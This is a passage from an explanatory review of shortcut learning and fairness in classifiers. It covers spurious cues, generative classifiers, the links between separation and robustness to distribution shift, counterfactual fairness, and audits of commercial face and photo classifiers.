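Under these conditions, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the cue is right and 0% where it is wrong. By then, the network has seen about as many examples as it would need to learn the XOR rule if there were no cue.

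In the proof, the cue's weights begin to grow exponentially early in training. The XOR weights can also grow, but their initial push is smaller by a factor of about √d. By the time they could become important, the network is already confident about most examples and the gradient has almost disappeared. Every batch contains fresh examples, so memorisation does not contribute, and the loss of gradient is enough to cause the failure.

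In real data, the share of counter-examples, λ, is usually fixed, so the outcome may be less severe. In simulations with d = 100, the network eventually learned the XOR rule if counter-examples were common enough, but it also kept the cue, using separate groups of neurons for the two. For a simplified model of a single neuron, LaBonte and Muthukumar calculate that the XOR weights grow at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ) × ln((1 − λ)/λ). This rate is about 0.28 when 5% of examples are counter-examples and 0.09 when 1% are, so learning the rule takes roughly three times as long at 1%.

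These results correct the first step of the argument. The XOR rule predicted the label perfectly, but training still favoured a less accurate cue. Training favours patterns that reduce the loss quickly, which not all predictive patterns do.

### Changing the training objective

If shortcuts arise because the loss on easy examples flattens, a training objective that keeps providing a gradient should reduce them. Li and colleagues tested this with generative classifiers. While a standard classifier estimates the probability of each label given the input, a generative classifier estimates the probability of the input given each label, then uses Bayes' rule to choose a label. To do this well for photographs of birds, it has to model the bird as well as the background.

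The researchers compared the two approaches on five datasets. For Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, the harder test was accuracy in the worst cell. For Camelyon, a set of tissue images, it was accuracy at a hospital that had supplied no training data. For FMoW, a set of satellite images, it was accuracy in the worst region on images taken later than the training images.

| Dataset | Ordinary test: standard | Ordinary test: generative | Harder test: standard | Harder test: generative |
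|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 61.4% |

The generative classifier did better on every harder test. But for images, it had a different design and far more weights, 395 million compared with 26 million in the smallest standard network. Making the standard network larger did not help on Waterbirds, but the difference in design could still explain some of the improvement.

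The comparison on text is cleaner, because Li and colleagues could train the same network in three ways on CivilComments. As a standard classifier, it had a worst-group accuracy of 35.7%. Training it to also predict the words of each comment without knowing the label left this almost unchanged, at 35.4%. When it was trained generatively, to predict the words given the label, worst-group accuracy rose to 61.4%, but average accuracy fell from 91.4% to 79.8%. The worst-group gain therefore came from the generative objective rather than from learning more about language in general.

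The researchers also measured gradients on CivilComments. In the standard classifier, the gradient from examples that fitted the cue soon vanished, and the gradient from counter-examples started high and later declined. In the generative classifier, both stayed at a similar level and rose slightly. The explanation predicts this, but a lasting gradient doesn't by itself show that the model is learning the core feature, because a generative model can always make a particular comment a little more probable.

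Changing the objective did not remove every shortcut. On CelebA, the generative classifier still scored 22 points lower on its worst group than on average. In a simulation with simple linear classifiers, the generative classifier barely used the shortcut cue when the core feature was reliable. When the researchers made the core feature four times as noisy, the generative classifier did worse than the standard one on both the ordinary and the harder test.

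### Exaggerating a correlation

A model can also make a correlation stronger than it was in the training data. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, call this bias amplification. They studied models that described photographs by naming both the activity and the person doing it. For each activity, they calculated the share of men:

number of men / (number of men + number of women)

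Men made up 33% of the people in the training photographs of cooking, but only 16% of the people in the model's descriptions of new cooking photographs. The researchers assumed that the proportion of men was the same in both sets of photographs. If that is right and the model recognised the cooking scenes correctly, it must have described at least half of the men in the new photographs as women.

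Across 212 activities in this dataset, imSitu, the existing skew towards one sex grew by an average of 5.0 percentage points, and by 7.2 points for activities in which at least 70% of the people were of one sex. For serving, the share of men fell from 40% to 12%. The average increase was 3.6 points in a second dataset, MS-COCO, where the model named objects instead of activities. However, fewer than half of the activities in imSitu showed any amplification.

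Training a model for accuracy can encourage this kind of exaggeration. If two thirds of the cooks in the data are women, and a photograph gives no clue to the cook's sex, the best guess is "woman". A model that makes this guess for every such photograph will be right two thirds of the time, but will label all of those cooks as women. Zhao and colleagues make the same point about simple classifiers trained on unbalanced labels. Clearer photographs should reduce the effect, because the model will have to guess less often.

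### Rarity without a shortcut

Blond men might have a high error rate simply because there are few of them. *ExMap* predicts that networks will use sex as a cue because blond men are so rare in CelebA. *Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection* (2022) also says networks use this cue because blond men make up 0.85% of the training data. But a network with few examples of blond men might also fail to learn how blond hair looks on men, for instance when it is very short, and a network can have either problem without the other.

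Overfitting, where good performance on training data does not carry over to new data, is worse in small cells. Even when Sagawa and colleagues trained a network to do better on its worst cell in Waterbirds, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on new images than on training images in the smallest cell, compared with 1.0 point lower in the largest. One of their methods assumes that this drop is inversely proportional to the square root of a cell's size. Under that assumption, the drop would be about seven times as large for blond men in CelebA as for women without blond hair.

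Researchers can separate the effect of rarity from that of the shortcut by removing the correlation without adding examples of the rare cell. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues did this by randomly discarding CelebA photographs until all four cells were the same size as the smallest, blond men, which left only 3.4% of the training data. A large network trained on this subset misclassified 15.1% of its worst cell, compared with more than half when trained on all the data. The network had no more blond men to learn from than before, so a shortage of examples can't explain most of the original error.

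However, discarding photographs also raised the share showing blond hair from 15% to 50%, which would make a network more likely to label anyone blond, whatever their sex. In Li and colleagues' experiments, balancing hair colour but not sex raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 50.5% to 68.9%, almost as high as their generative classifier's. Some of the failure on blond men is therefore probably due to the rarity of blond hair in general.

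Nagarajan and colleagues changed the correlation in the opposite way. They began with two copies of each image, one with a cue that matched the label and one with a cue that did not. They then duplicated the matching images until there were ten for every mismatched one. Duplication did not change the information about the core feature, but networks trained on the enlarged set relied more on the cue. The result held for handwritten digits and photographs of objects.

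In another test, Sagawa and colleagues kept the counter-examples at 10% of an artificial dataset but replaced the cue with noise. Large models then no longer did worse than small ones in the worst cell. This shows that the cue had caused the harm from larger models, but we can infer little from it about rarity among people, because without the cue nothing visible distinguished the rare examples from the others, whereas blond men differ from blond women in many ways.

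The number of counter-examples also matters, even when the correlation stays the same. Dharmasiri and colleagues trained networks on random subsets of Waterbirds, in which about 5% of the birds were on the "wrong" background whatever the size of the subset. With smaller subsets, average accuracy stayed high but worst-group accuracy fell substantially. A shortcut may therefore do more damage in a small dataset than in a large one with the same proportions.

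Even when errors seem to come from a group's rarity, a hidden cue can be involved. Nagarajan and colleagues tinted most of a set of cat and dog photographs blue and the rest green, with no link between the tint and the animal. When they tested a network on photographs that were all green, its accuracy dropped by at least 20 points. They traced the drop to a correlation, invisible to people, between the animal and a pattern in the difference between two colour channels.

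## When fairness and robustness to shift are the same property

By this argument, a classifier that relies less on a shortcut should be both fairer and more robust. Makar and D'Amour proved a version of this for one kind of problem, under several assumptions about how the data arose. If a classifier satisfies separation, meaning that its predictions do not depend on a person's group once the true label is fixed, its overall performance stays the same when the mix of groups and labels changes.

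### Working backwards from an image

In anti-causal prediction, a classifier infers a cause from its effect, such as pneumonia from how the lungs look on an X-ray. In Makar and D'Amour's notation, Y is the label (pneumonia or healthy), V is the protected attribute (the patient's sex) and X is the image. Y and V both affect X, but neither affects the other. Y and V can still be correlated, for instance because of how a hospital selects its patients.

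Makar and D'Amour also assume that pneumonia affects the image only through certain signs, written X*, that look the same in both sexes. A good enough classifier could recover them from the image. These signs are the core feature, and anything in the image that depends on sex alone is a possible shortcut.

In a hypothetical family of hospitals, the same share of patients has pneumonia at each hospital, and the X-rays in a given cell, such as women with pneumonia, have the same distribution everywhere. The hospitals differ only in the proportion of women among their ill patients and among their healthy ones. A classifier's risk at a hospital is its average loss over the patients there. The classifier is risk-invariant if this risk is the same at every hospital in the family.

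### Why separation keeps the risk constant

The overall risk is a weighted sum of the risks in the four cells. If R is the risk in a cell, w is the proportion of women among the ill and u is their proportion among the healthy, then:

risk = P(ill) × [w × R(ill women) + (1 − w) × R(ill men)] + P(healthy) × [u × R(healthy women) + (1 − u) × R(healthy men)]

The proof takes three steps.

1. Moving from one hospital to another changes only w and u. Each cell contains the same kind of images as before, so the four cell risks stay the same.
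2. Under separation, ill women and ill men receive the same distribution of scores. The loss depends only on the score and the label, so R(ill women) = R(ill men). For the same reason, R(healthy women) = R(healthy men).
3. Each bracket is now an average of two equal numbers, so w and u no longer matter. The risk at every hospital is P(ill) × R(ill) + P(healthy) × R(healthy).

The converse also holds. The first bracket contains only women when w is 1 and only men when w is 0, so if the risk is the same in both cases, R(ill women) must equal R(ill men). The same reasoning applies to u and the healthy patients.

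When a classifier answers yes or no and its risk is its error rate, equal cell risks mean equal false negative rates and equal false positive rates across groups, so equalised odds and robustness to a changing mix are the same property. When a classifier gives a score, separation is stricter than risk invariance, because two groups can have the same average loss but different distributions of scores.

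Neither property makes a classifier accurate. One that flags patients at random satisfies both.

### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all patients are ill, and that most ill patients in the training data are women while most healthy ones are men. One classifier relies partly on sex. It misclassifies 2% of patients who fit that pattern (ill women and healthy men) and 40% of those who don't (ill men and healthy women). Another classifier uses only signs of disease and misclassifies 15% of patients in each of the four groups. The table assumes that the share of patients who fit the pattern is the same among the ill and the healthy.

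| Patients whose sex matches the label | Error rate: shortcut classifier | Error rate: core-feature classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (training data) | 3.9% | 15% |
| 80% | 9.6% | 15% |
| 50% | 21% | 15% |
| 10% | 36.2% | 15% |

The two classifiers are equally accurate when about 66% of patients match. Above that, the shortcut classifier is more accurate, so a developer who knew the match rate would stay above 66% would have no reason based on accuracy to give up the shortcut.

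The shortcut classifier misses 2% of ill women and 40% of ill men, a fairness gap of 38 percentage points. The gap is the same in every row because it depends only on errors within cells. It also determines how quickly accuracy falls as fewer patients match. The error rate is 2% plus 38 points times the share of patients who do not match, so a fall in matching from 95% to 50% adds 0.45 × 38 = 17.1 points. If the gap were zero, the change in the mix of patients would not affect the error rate.

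An audit that compared only accuracy would miss the gap. In the training data, 95% of women and 95% of men match, so the error rate is 3.9% for both sexes. The classifier rarely misses ill women but wrongly flags 40% of healthy women, and for men the pattern is the reverse. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, warn against the opposite mistake of treating a difference in performance as proof that the model is at fault. Even the best possible model usually performs unequally across groups when the groups' data differ.

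The top row of the table also illustrates a more general result about methods that remove information about a protected attribute from a model's internal representation. In *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, Jones and Glocker (2025) prove that if the test data have the same distribution as the training data, a method that removes anything ordinary training would have used also loses information useful for predicting the label. Removing the information can help accuracy only if its link to the label weakens or disappears when the model is used.

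### The best risk-invariant classifier

Makar and D'Amour also proved that the best risk-invariant classifier estimates the probability of pneumonia from X* alone, and that this classifier satisfies separation.

The classifier that makes full use of X* is the best risk-invariant classifier. At a hospital where sex and pneumonia are unrelated, knowing a patient's sex does not help predict pneumonia, so no classifier can do better than this one. Its risk is the same at every hospital, as is that of any other risk-invariant classifier, so none of them can do better elsewhere either. It also satisfies separation, because the signs of pneumonia look the same in ill men and ill women, and a prediction from those signs alone cannot differ systematically between them.

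The usual trade-off between fairness and accuracy still exists on the training data, where the most accurate classifier would use sex and so violate separation. But a developer who wants the best performance that stays constant across hospitals does not have to give up separation to get it.

Independence, which requires equal rates of positive predictions for men and women, conflicts with achieving the best performance that stays constant under shift. In the worked example, the core-feature classifier would flag 81.5% of women and 18.5% of men in the training data, because far more of the women are ill. The difference disappears only in data where sex and illness are unrelated. To flag both sexes equally in the training data, a classifier would have to treat being female as evidence against illness.

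### The pneumonia experiment

Makar and D'Amour tested these results on CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. They kept 21,232 studies in which the patient either definitely had pneumonia or had no abnormal finding. Leaving out other lung conditions made the task easier than real diagnosis, because some of them look like pneumonia.

A classifier could easily use sex as a shortcut. In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, the study that inspired the experiment, a network identified a patient's sex from a chest X-ray with an AUC of 0.96. Makar and D'Amour created a strong correlation between sex and pneumonia by leaving out many of the healthy women. In the training data, 30% of patients had pneumonia, and women made up 90% of the ill and men 90% of the healthy. About four in five women therefore had pneumonia, compared with fewer than one in twenty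 men.

They trained the same type of image network in four ways:

- **Standard training** simply minimised the loss, with a penalty on large weights.
- **A separation penalty** discouraged differences between men's and women's internal features among patients with the same label.
- **An independence penalty** discouraged differences between all men and all women, whatever their labels.
- **A weighted penalty** also compared all men with all women, but gave patients weights that imitated a population in which sex and pneumonia were unrelated.

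The formula for these weights made an ill man count about 17 times as much as an ill woman. The weighted penalty is meant to find the best risk-invariant classifier, so in theory it should also produce separation.

Makar and D'Amour tested each network on six mixtures, in which the share of patients whose sex matched the label was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% or 95%. They measured robustness as the difference between the highest and lowest loss across the six. They measured violations of separation by comparing the average scores of men and women with the same label.

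The network trained in the standard way performed best on the training mixture, but its performance fell quickly as the correlation weakened or reversed. It was the least robust and the least fair. The separation penalty reduced the network's reliance on sex without removing it. The weighted penalty did worse than both on the training mixture but better than both on the mixtures that differed most from it. It also came closer to separation than the separation penalty did.

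The likely reason is that each comparison had too little data. Training used batches of 64 images, and an average batch would have contained about two men with pneumonia. The separation penalty compared those two with the women who had pneumonia, which made its estimates unreliable, whereas the weighted penalty could compare all the men with all the women. Weights can also become unstable when some combinations of group and label are very rare, so Makar and D'Amour recommend checking which penalty carries over better from training to validation data.

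As the theory predicts, the independence penalty made average scores for men and women more alike than the weighted penalty did, but the network was less robust. The network had learned to use sex in the opposite direction, to offset the higher rate of pneumonia among women.

The experiment supports the theory, but it covers only one attribute, one dataset and four training methods. The reported uncertainty comes from resampling the test set, so it does not show how much the results would vary if the networks were retrained. The test is also narrower than the theorem because the six mixtures changed the sex ratio among ill and healthy patients at the same time. Gaps of different sizes between men's and women's error rates can then cancel out in the overall error rate. Suppose a classifier gets 10% of ill women, 24% of ill men, 5% of healthy women and 11% of healthy men wrong. With 30% of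 patients ill, its overall error rate is 10.7% on all six mixtures, although its error rate for men is more than twice that for women with the same label.

### Testing the assumptions

The proof that separation keeps the risk constant relies only on cell risks staying the same. The claim about the best classifier also requires signs of disease to look the same in every group. Makar and D'Amour give electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, as an example where this fails, because heart conditions look very different in children and adults.

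If a disease is harder to see in women, a classifier may miss more ill women than ill men even if it doesn't use sex as a shortcut. Separation would still make its risk constant, but to achieve it developers might have to find better signs of the disease in women or accept more errors on men. Pfohl and colleagues examined six ways in which groups can differ. Optimal prediction guaranteed separation in only one, where a condition was more common in one group but looked the same in both. Even then, the guarantee held only if the model had no information about group membership beyond what the condition itself revealed.

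Every combination of label and attribute must also appear in the training data. If no man in the data has pneumonia, we cannot use it to measure how well a classifier detects pneumonia in men. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested the effect of missing combinations on Waterbirds. When 95% of the training birds were on the matching background, accuracy on the worst combination was 73.8%. When all of them were, it fell to 38.4%. Both networks could recognise the birds, since each reached about 94% on its worst combination with the backgrounds replaced by plain grey. But with two combinations missing, the training photographs gave no evidence that the label depended on the bird rather than the background.

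The theorem covers only changes in the mix of V and Y. If pneumonia becomes more or less common, the risk can change even under separation. For example, a classifier that misses 20% of the ill and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy, in both sexes, has an overall error rate of 9.5% when 30% of patients are ill and 6.5% when 10% are ill. The error rates for men and women still remain equal. Makar and D'Amour note that reweighting the risk would extend their result to this case.

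A change within a cell is more serious. A new scanner, or a later stage of illness at arrival, could affect ill women and ill men differently, so error rates that are equal at one hospital may not stay equal at another. Selection can have a similar effect. Pfohl and colleagues show that if a patient's chance of entering the dataset depends on their group, good prediction within that dataset does not guarantee separation in the wider population.

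The labels must also be correct. Suppose doctors overlook the disease in 25 of 100 ill women and record them as healthy, but diagnose every ill man correctly. A classifier that perfectly reproduces these records satisfies separation when measured against them, yet it misses a quarter of the ill women and none of the ill men.

Jones and Glocker created this kind of error in 11 combinations of medical image dataset and protected attribute by relabelling 25% of the ill people in one group as healthy, then tested the classifiers on correct labels. The loss of accuracy depended on how easily a network could identify the group from the image. Where the AUC for identifying the group was below 0.9, as for sex in photographs of skin, accuracy did not fall significantly. The classifier applied roughly the same rule to everyone, and the correct labels from the other group outweighed the errors. As the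 AUC rose, accuracy in the mislabelled group fell further, because a network that can tell the groups apart can learn the wrong rule for one of them. Chest X-rays, with an AUC of up to 0.99 for sex, are therefore especially vulnerable.

### When a different criterion fits

Many prediction problems run from cause to effect, such as predicting heart disease from blood pressure, which contributes to the disease. If people's exposure to pollution or stress changes, the blood pressures of those who develop heart disease may change too. The distribution of cases within each cell then changes along with the proportions of the cells, so the model's risk in each cell may also change.

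Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, studied how the right criterion depends on the direction of cause and effect. They call a model counterfactually invariant if its prediction for a person would have been the same if an irrelevant attribute had been different. Nobody can observe that alternative version of the person, but an invariant model must satisfy statistical conditions that researchers can test.

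In anti-causal problems, where the label causes the input, the model must satisfy separation. When the input causes the label, the required condition depends on why the attribute and the label are correlated. The model must satisfy independence if they share a common cause, and separation if the correlation arises only from how people entered the dataset. In experiments, training a model to satisfy the wrong condition could make its performance worse.

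*Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) shows that a model can satisfy the condition while its predictions still depend heavily on the attribute, so satisfying it does not prove that the model is invariant. Veitch and colleagues prove that an invariant model is the most accurate one across different settings when the correlation is "purely spurious". It may not be the most accurate when some information about the label is tied to the attribute, as when ageing and a disease change the same part of the eye.

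Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, applied the idea to protected attributes. A prediction is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. They identified three sources of bias in data, each with a matching criterion.

The first is biased recording. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 people in each of two groups commit a crime, but the police record 160 of the offenders in one group and 80 in the other. A classifier that identified every offender and nobody else would flag 20% of each group, so it would satisfy independence. But measured against police records, its false positive rate would be 4.8% in the heavily policed group and 13.0% in the other. Enforcing separation on these records would make a perfect classifier worse. Independence is the right criterion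 here if the true crime rates are the same.

Separation is appropriate when both the label and the protected attribute affect who enters the data. For example, people with a disease and people with higher incomes may both be more likely to have laboratory tests. Calibration by group is appropriate when entry depends on the protected attribute and the information used for prediction, as when a bank has data only on the customers it attracts.

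Anthis and Veitch checked these results on an income dataset. They added an artificial protected attribute and each kind of bias in turn, then built a counterfactually fair model by averaging the predictions a person would receive as a member of each group. The table gives the difference between groups on each criterion, in percentage points. For calibration, this is the difference in how often a positive prediction was right.

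| Source of bias | Independence | Separation | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels recorded differently by group | under 0.1 | 9.1 | 81.6 |
| Entry depends on group and label | 13.2 | 0.2 | 22.3 |
| Entry depends on group and predictors | 14.3 | 7.9 | 0.4 |

In each row, the difference is close to zero only on the matching criterion. An auditor who chose another criterion would have found a large violation in a model that was fair by construction.

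The gains in accuracy were small. On data without the bias, the fair model was 1.7 percentage points more accurate than an ordinary model when the labels were biased, 1.0 point more accurate when entry depended on the label, and no more accurate when entry depended on the predictors. With biased labels, it was still 4.7 points less accurate than a model trained on correct labels.

Counterfactual fairness also raises a philosophical problem. Anthis and Veitch imagine a Black defendant named Bob and ask what it would mean for him to have been white. It could mean that he had white parents but grew up in the same neighbourhood, or that his whole family history was different. Makar and D'Amour avoid the problem by comparing risks across populations, which does not require counterfactuals about individuals.

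Developers still have to know how their data arose, and they may not be able to work this out from the data alone. Jones and Glocker call this the "no fair lunch" problem. They argue that for any training set, researchers can construct opposing causal explanations that fit the data equally well but require different corrections. For example, a higher rate of recorded disease among women could reflect a real difference, biased diagnosis or the way a hospital chose its patients. Developers need to know about the hospital to decide between these explanations, and deciding which differences a model may use is partly an ethical judgement.

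### A broader claim of equivalence

Mehta (2025), in *When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?*, makes the much broader claim that unfairness, shortcuts and imbalanced data can have equivalent effects on accuracy, and that a single measure can predict when they do. The measure is the conditional mutual information between a model's prediction and an attribute, given the true label, which is how much information the attribute gives about the prediction once the label is known. It is zero exactly when separation holds.

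This bias measure is a reasonable way to quantify violations of separation, but Mehta's main theorem, which uses it to predict worst-group accuracy, is false. The theorem states that a model with nearly the same bias on two sufficiently similar datasets must have nearly the same worst-group accuracy on both. As a counterexample, suppose a model gets every clear photograph right and half of all blurred ones wrong, whatever the group. One dataset contains only clear photographs, while the other has half the photographs in each cell blurred. The bias is zero on both, and the datasets overlap by half, well above the threshold of about 0.2 that Mehta suggests. But worst-group accuracy is 100% on the first and 75% on the second.

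The proof goes wrong at its first step. It uses Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, to put an upper limit on the error rate, but the inequality gives a lower limit.

Mehta also gives a formula that converts the strength of a spurious correlation into an equivalent imbalance between groups. If the labels are balanced and the cue matches the label in 95% of cases, the formula gives 19 to 1, which is just the ratio of matching to non-matching cases. This does not show that the two problems harm accuracy equally, and an experiment by Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues suggests they may not. Replacing the cue with noise removed the harm from larger models, even though the imbalance remained.

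Mehta's experiments give little support to the theory, because some of the baseline scores are far below those in earlier papers. The table compares worst-group accuracy for three methods. Group DRO, by Sagawa and colleagues, trains for the worst cell. Just Train Twice gives extra weight to examples that a first model gets wrong. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), by Kirichenko and colleagues, retrains only a network's last layer, using data with cells of equal size. The earlier scores for Group DRO on images come from Sagawa and colleagues, and the other earlier scores come from a comparison by Kirichenko and colleagues.

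| Dataset | Method | Mehta | Earlier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Group DRO | 73.8% | 91.4% |
| Waterbirds | Just Train Twice | 72.1% | 86.7% |
| Waterbirds | DFR | 75.2% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | Group DRO | 81.4% | 88.9% |
| CelebA | Just Train Twice | 78.9% | 81.1% |
| CelebA | DFR | 83.1% | 88.3% |
| CivilComments | Group DRO | 69.7% | 69.9% |
| CivilComments | Just Train Twice | 67.2% | 69.3% |
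| CivilComments | DFR | 71.4% | 70.1% |

The scores on CivilComments are similar, but those on Waterbirds are 15 to 18 points lower. A separate test of DFR in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) gave 92.6% on Waterbirds, close to the original result. Weak regularisation may explain part of the shortfall for Group DRO. Mehta used a weight penalty of 0.0001, and Sagawa and colleagues got only 76.9% with that setting when they trained the network to convergence. But Mehta also stopped training early, and early stopping alone had raised Sagawa and colleagues' score to 86.0%.

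These differences matter because Mehta's evidence is gaps of only 2 to 6 points in worst-group accuracy between pairs of datasets. One of the gaps also conflicts with the paper's baseline results. The paper reports an observed difference of 5.1 points between CelebA and CivilComments, close to the predicted 4.8, but in the baseline results the difference is 10.1 points for standard training and 11.7 for each of the other three methods.

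## Face and photo systems: which cues caused the errors

Makar and D'Amour created the link between sex and pneumonia themselves, so they knew which cue to test for. With commercial software, researchers usually see only the errors and have to infer the cause from them. Several failures of photo and face software have become standard examples of bias, but the evidence that a shortcut caused them ranges from fairly good to almost none.

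### Google Photos

In 2015, the software developer Jacky Alciné found that Google Photos had labelled pictures of him and a friend, both Black, as "gorillas". Google apologised and stopped the app from using the label. Journalists at *Wired* in 2018 and *The New York Times* in 2023 found that the app still would not identify gorillas in photographs.

Arjovsky interprets the error as the result of a spurious correlation. If most people in the training photographs had light skin, a dark face would have counted as evidence against "person", much as a beach can count as evidence against "cow". This is plausible, but outsiders could not check it because Google did not release the classifier or its training data. The network might also have seen too few dark-skinned people to learn what their faces look like, which would be a problem of rarity rather than a shortcut. Yonatan Zunger, a Google engineer,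 said at the time that the app had previously labelled people of all races as dogs, so the classifier may have been poor at separating people from animals in general. That would not explain why it made this particular mistake with Black people.

One way to test the shortcut explanation is to lighten or darken a photograph and see whether the label changes. Outsiders could not do this after Google blocked the label, because it no longer appeared on any photograph. Blocking a label also leaves the underlying classifier unchanged, so it keeps whatever cue it had learned.

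### Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) more systematically tested commercial gender classifiers from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++. They collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, with similar numbers of women and men, and of dark-skinned and light-skinned people. Earlier test sets contained mostly light-skinned people, so high average accuracy could hide errors on people with darker skin. All three classifiers were much less accurate on dark-skinned women than on any other group.

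Raji and Buolamwini repeated the audit a year later. The three companies had released new versions that made far fewer errors on dark-skinned women, while classifiers from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, did badly on the same group. The improvement shows that much of the gap was avoidable, but not what caused it, because more varied photographs, a better network or a different cut-off between "male" and "female" could each have reduced the errors.

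*Gender Shades* is an observational audit, which compares error rates between groups of real people. People with darker skin may also differ in hair, make-up, facial structure or clothing, and any of these could cause the errors. An experimental audit changes one attribute of an image, keeps the rest as constant as possible and measures the effect on the classifier's output.

### Changing the skin tone

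*Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues, 2018) is an early audit of this kind. Most of the team worked at IBM, and they tested the company's Watson classifier as it stood in August 2018. The terms of use barred them from using the original photographs, so they collected 1,204 similar ones from the same six parliaments. The table shows the accuracy of Watson and of three other classifiers that the team trained.

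| Classifier | Dark-skinned women | Light-skinned women | Dark-skinned men | Light-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM Watson | 82.5% | 98.5% | 99.3% | 99.5% |
| Small network trained on CelebA | 70.5% | 86.8% | 95.7% | 97.5% |
| Watson's face features, hair cropped out | 66.3% | 80.6% | 91.5% | 96.9% |
| ResNet-50 features, hair cropped out | 82.5% | 97.6% | 95.5% | 97.2% |

To change skin tone, the researchers split each image into one channel for brightness and two for colour. Almost all the variation in skin tone among the politicians was in the brightness channel. One method shifted the brightness by a fixed amount. Another rearranged the brightness values to match those of another person's skin, which gave more realistic results. Watson gives each face a score from 0 (female) to 1 (male), so the researchers could detect changes too small to alter the predicted gender.

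Changing skin tone had little effect on most scores. When Muthukumar and colleagues lightened the skin of dark-skinned women in photos with the more realistic method, 76.6% of the scores changed by no more than 0.1. When they darkened the skin of light-skinned women, the figure was 92.1%. Watson misclassified only two more of the 296 light-skinned women after the darkening. The researchers conclude that skin type by itself has a minimal effect.

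"Minimal" slightly understates the effect of skin tone on Watson's errors for dark-skinned women. Watson misclassified 33 to 37 of the 212 dark-skinned women, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses. Lightening their skin in the photos corrected nine of these errors with the realistic method and five with the simpler one. The realistic method therefore corrected about a quarter of the errors. Even if it caused no new ones, the error rate would still have been 11% to 13%, compared with 1.5% for light-skinned women, so skin tone can explain only a small part of the gap.

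### Hair and make-up

Muthukumar and colleagues noticed that most of the dark-skinned women Watson misclassified as men had short hair. They labelled every woman in the collection as short-haired or long-haired and compared Watson's accuracy on the two groups.

| | Accuracy, short hair | Accuracy, long hair | Share with short hair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark-skinned women | 75% | 92% | 72% |
| Light-skinned women | 90% | 99.5% | 46% |

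These figures imply overall accuracies of about 80% and 95%, which do not quite match the earlier ones, so they are only approximate. They still allow a rough estimate of how much hair length contributed. If only 46% of the dark-skinned women had worn their hair short, Watson's accuracy on them would have been

0.46 × 75% + 0.54 × 92% ≈ 84%

and the gap between dark-skinned and light-skinned women would have been 11 points instead of 15. On this estimate, the difference in hair length accounts for a little under a third of the gap, provided that hair itself caused the errors.

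The researchers nevertheless rejected hair as the main cause. The commercial service could not analyse a face without its surroundings, so they trained new classifiers on 20,000 CelebA photographs cropped to remove the hair. The gap between dark-skinned and light-skinned women remained, at about 14 and 15 points (last two rows of the first table).

This experiment shows that a classifier can have a large gap without using hair. It does not rule out that Watson used hair, because the cropped classifiers had to rely on other features and might have made different mistakes, even if the gaps were the same size.

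Muthukumar and colleagues looked for an explanation in the small network they had trained on CelebA. They used a method that searches for the least image content that would produce the same answer on its own. It highlighted the lips, eyes and cheeks for women, with the lips often pink or red, and the nose and forehead for men. The researchers suggest that the network had learned to treat make-up as a sign of a woman because celebrities wear so much of it. They also note that the shape of the lips and cheekbones differs on average between women of European and African descent, so a network trained mainly on women of European descent may recognise women of African descent less well.

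The evidence on make-up is weaker than the evidence on skin tone. The researchers did not add make-up to any face or remove it from any, and their explanations came from a network that was less accurate than Watson. An explanation of why the network recognised some women correctly does not establish why it failed on others.

### Varying synthetic faces

Hair is difficult to change convincingly in a real photograph, so Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, generated faces with StyleGAN2, a network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic portrait. Changing the numbers in a particular direction changes mainly one attribute, such as age or hair length.

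To find these directions, the researchers generated 5,000 faces, paid people to rate their attributes, and fitted simple models that predicted the ratings from the numbers. The directions overlapped at first, so shortening the hair also made a face look more masculine. The researchers corrected each direction to reduce such side effects. They then generated 1,000 sets of eight otherwise similar faces, one for each combination of lighter or darker skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance.

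Human raters also judged the finished faces, because the generator did not always produce what the researchers intended. In one example, the raters saw a man in an image meant to show a woman. A synthetic face has no true gender, so an "error" here means that a classifier disagreed with the raters. The researchers discarded unrealistic or ambiguous faces and, for the main comparison, faces of children and teenagers, which left 5,335 faces.

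They tested two networks of their own, one trained on CelebA and one on FairFace, a collection designed to be more balanced by race, sex and age. On photographs of the politicians, both made the most errors on dark-skinned women, as the commercial systems had. On the synthetic faces, both made more errors on women than on men, and more on short-haired women than on long-haired ones, but changing skin tone had no consistent effect.

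Balakrishnan and colleagues also used a regression to predict each network's errors from all the rated attributes together. Facial hair, gender, make-up, hair length and age had significant effects, while the effect of skin colour was negligible. They conclude that the politicians' photographs had misled auditors because hair length and skin colour were correlated among the women. An auditor who did not account for hair length would mistake a problem with short-haired women for a problem with dark-skinned women.

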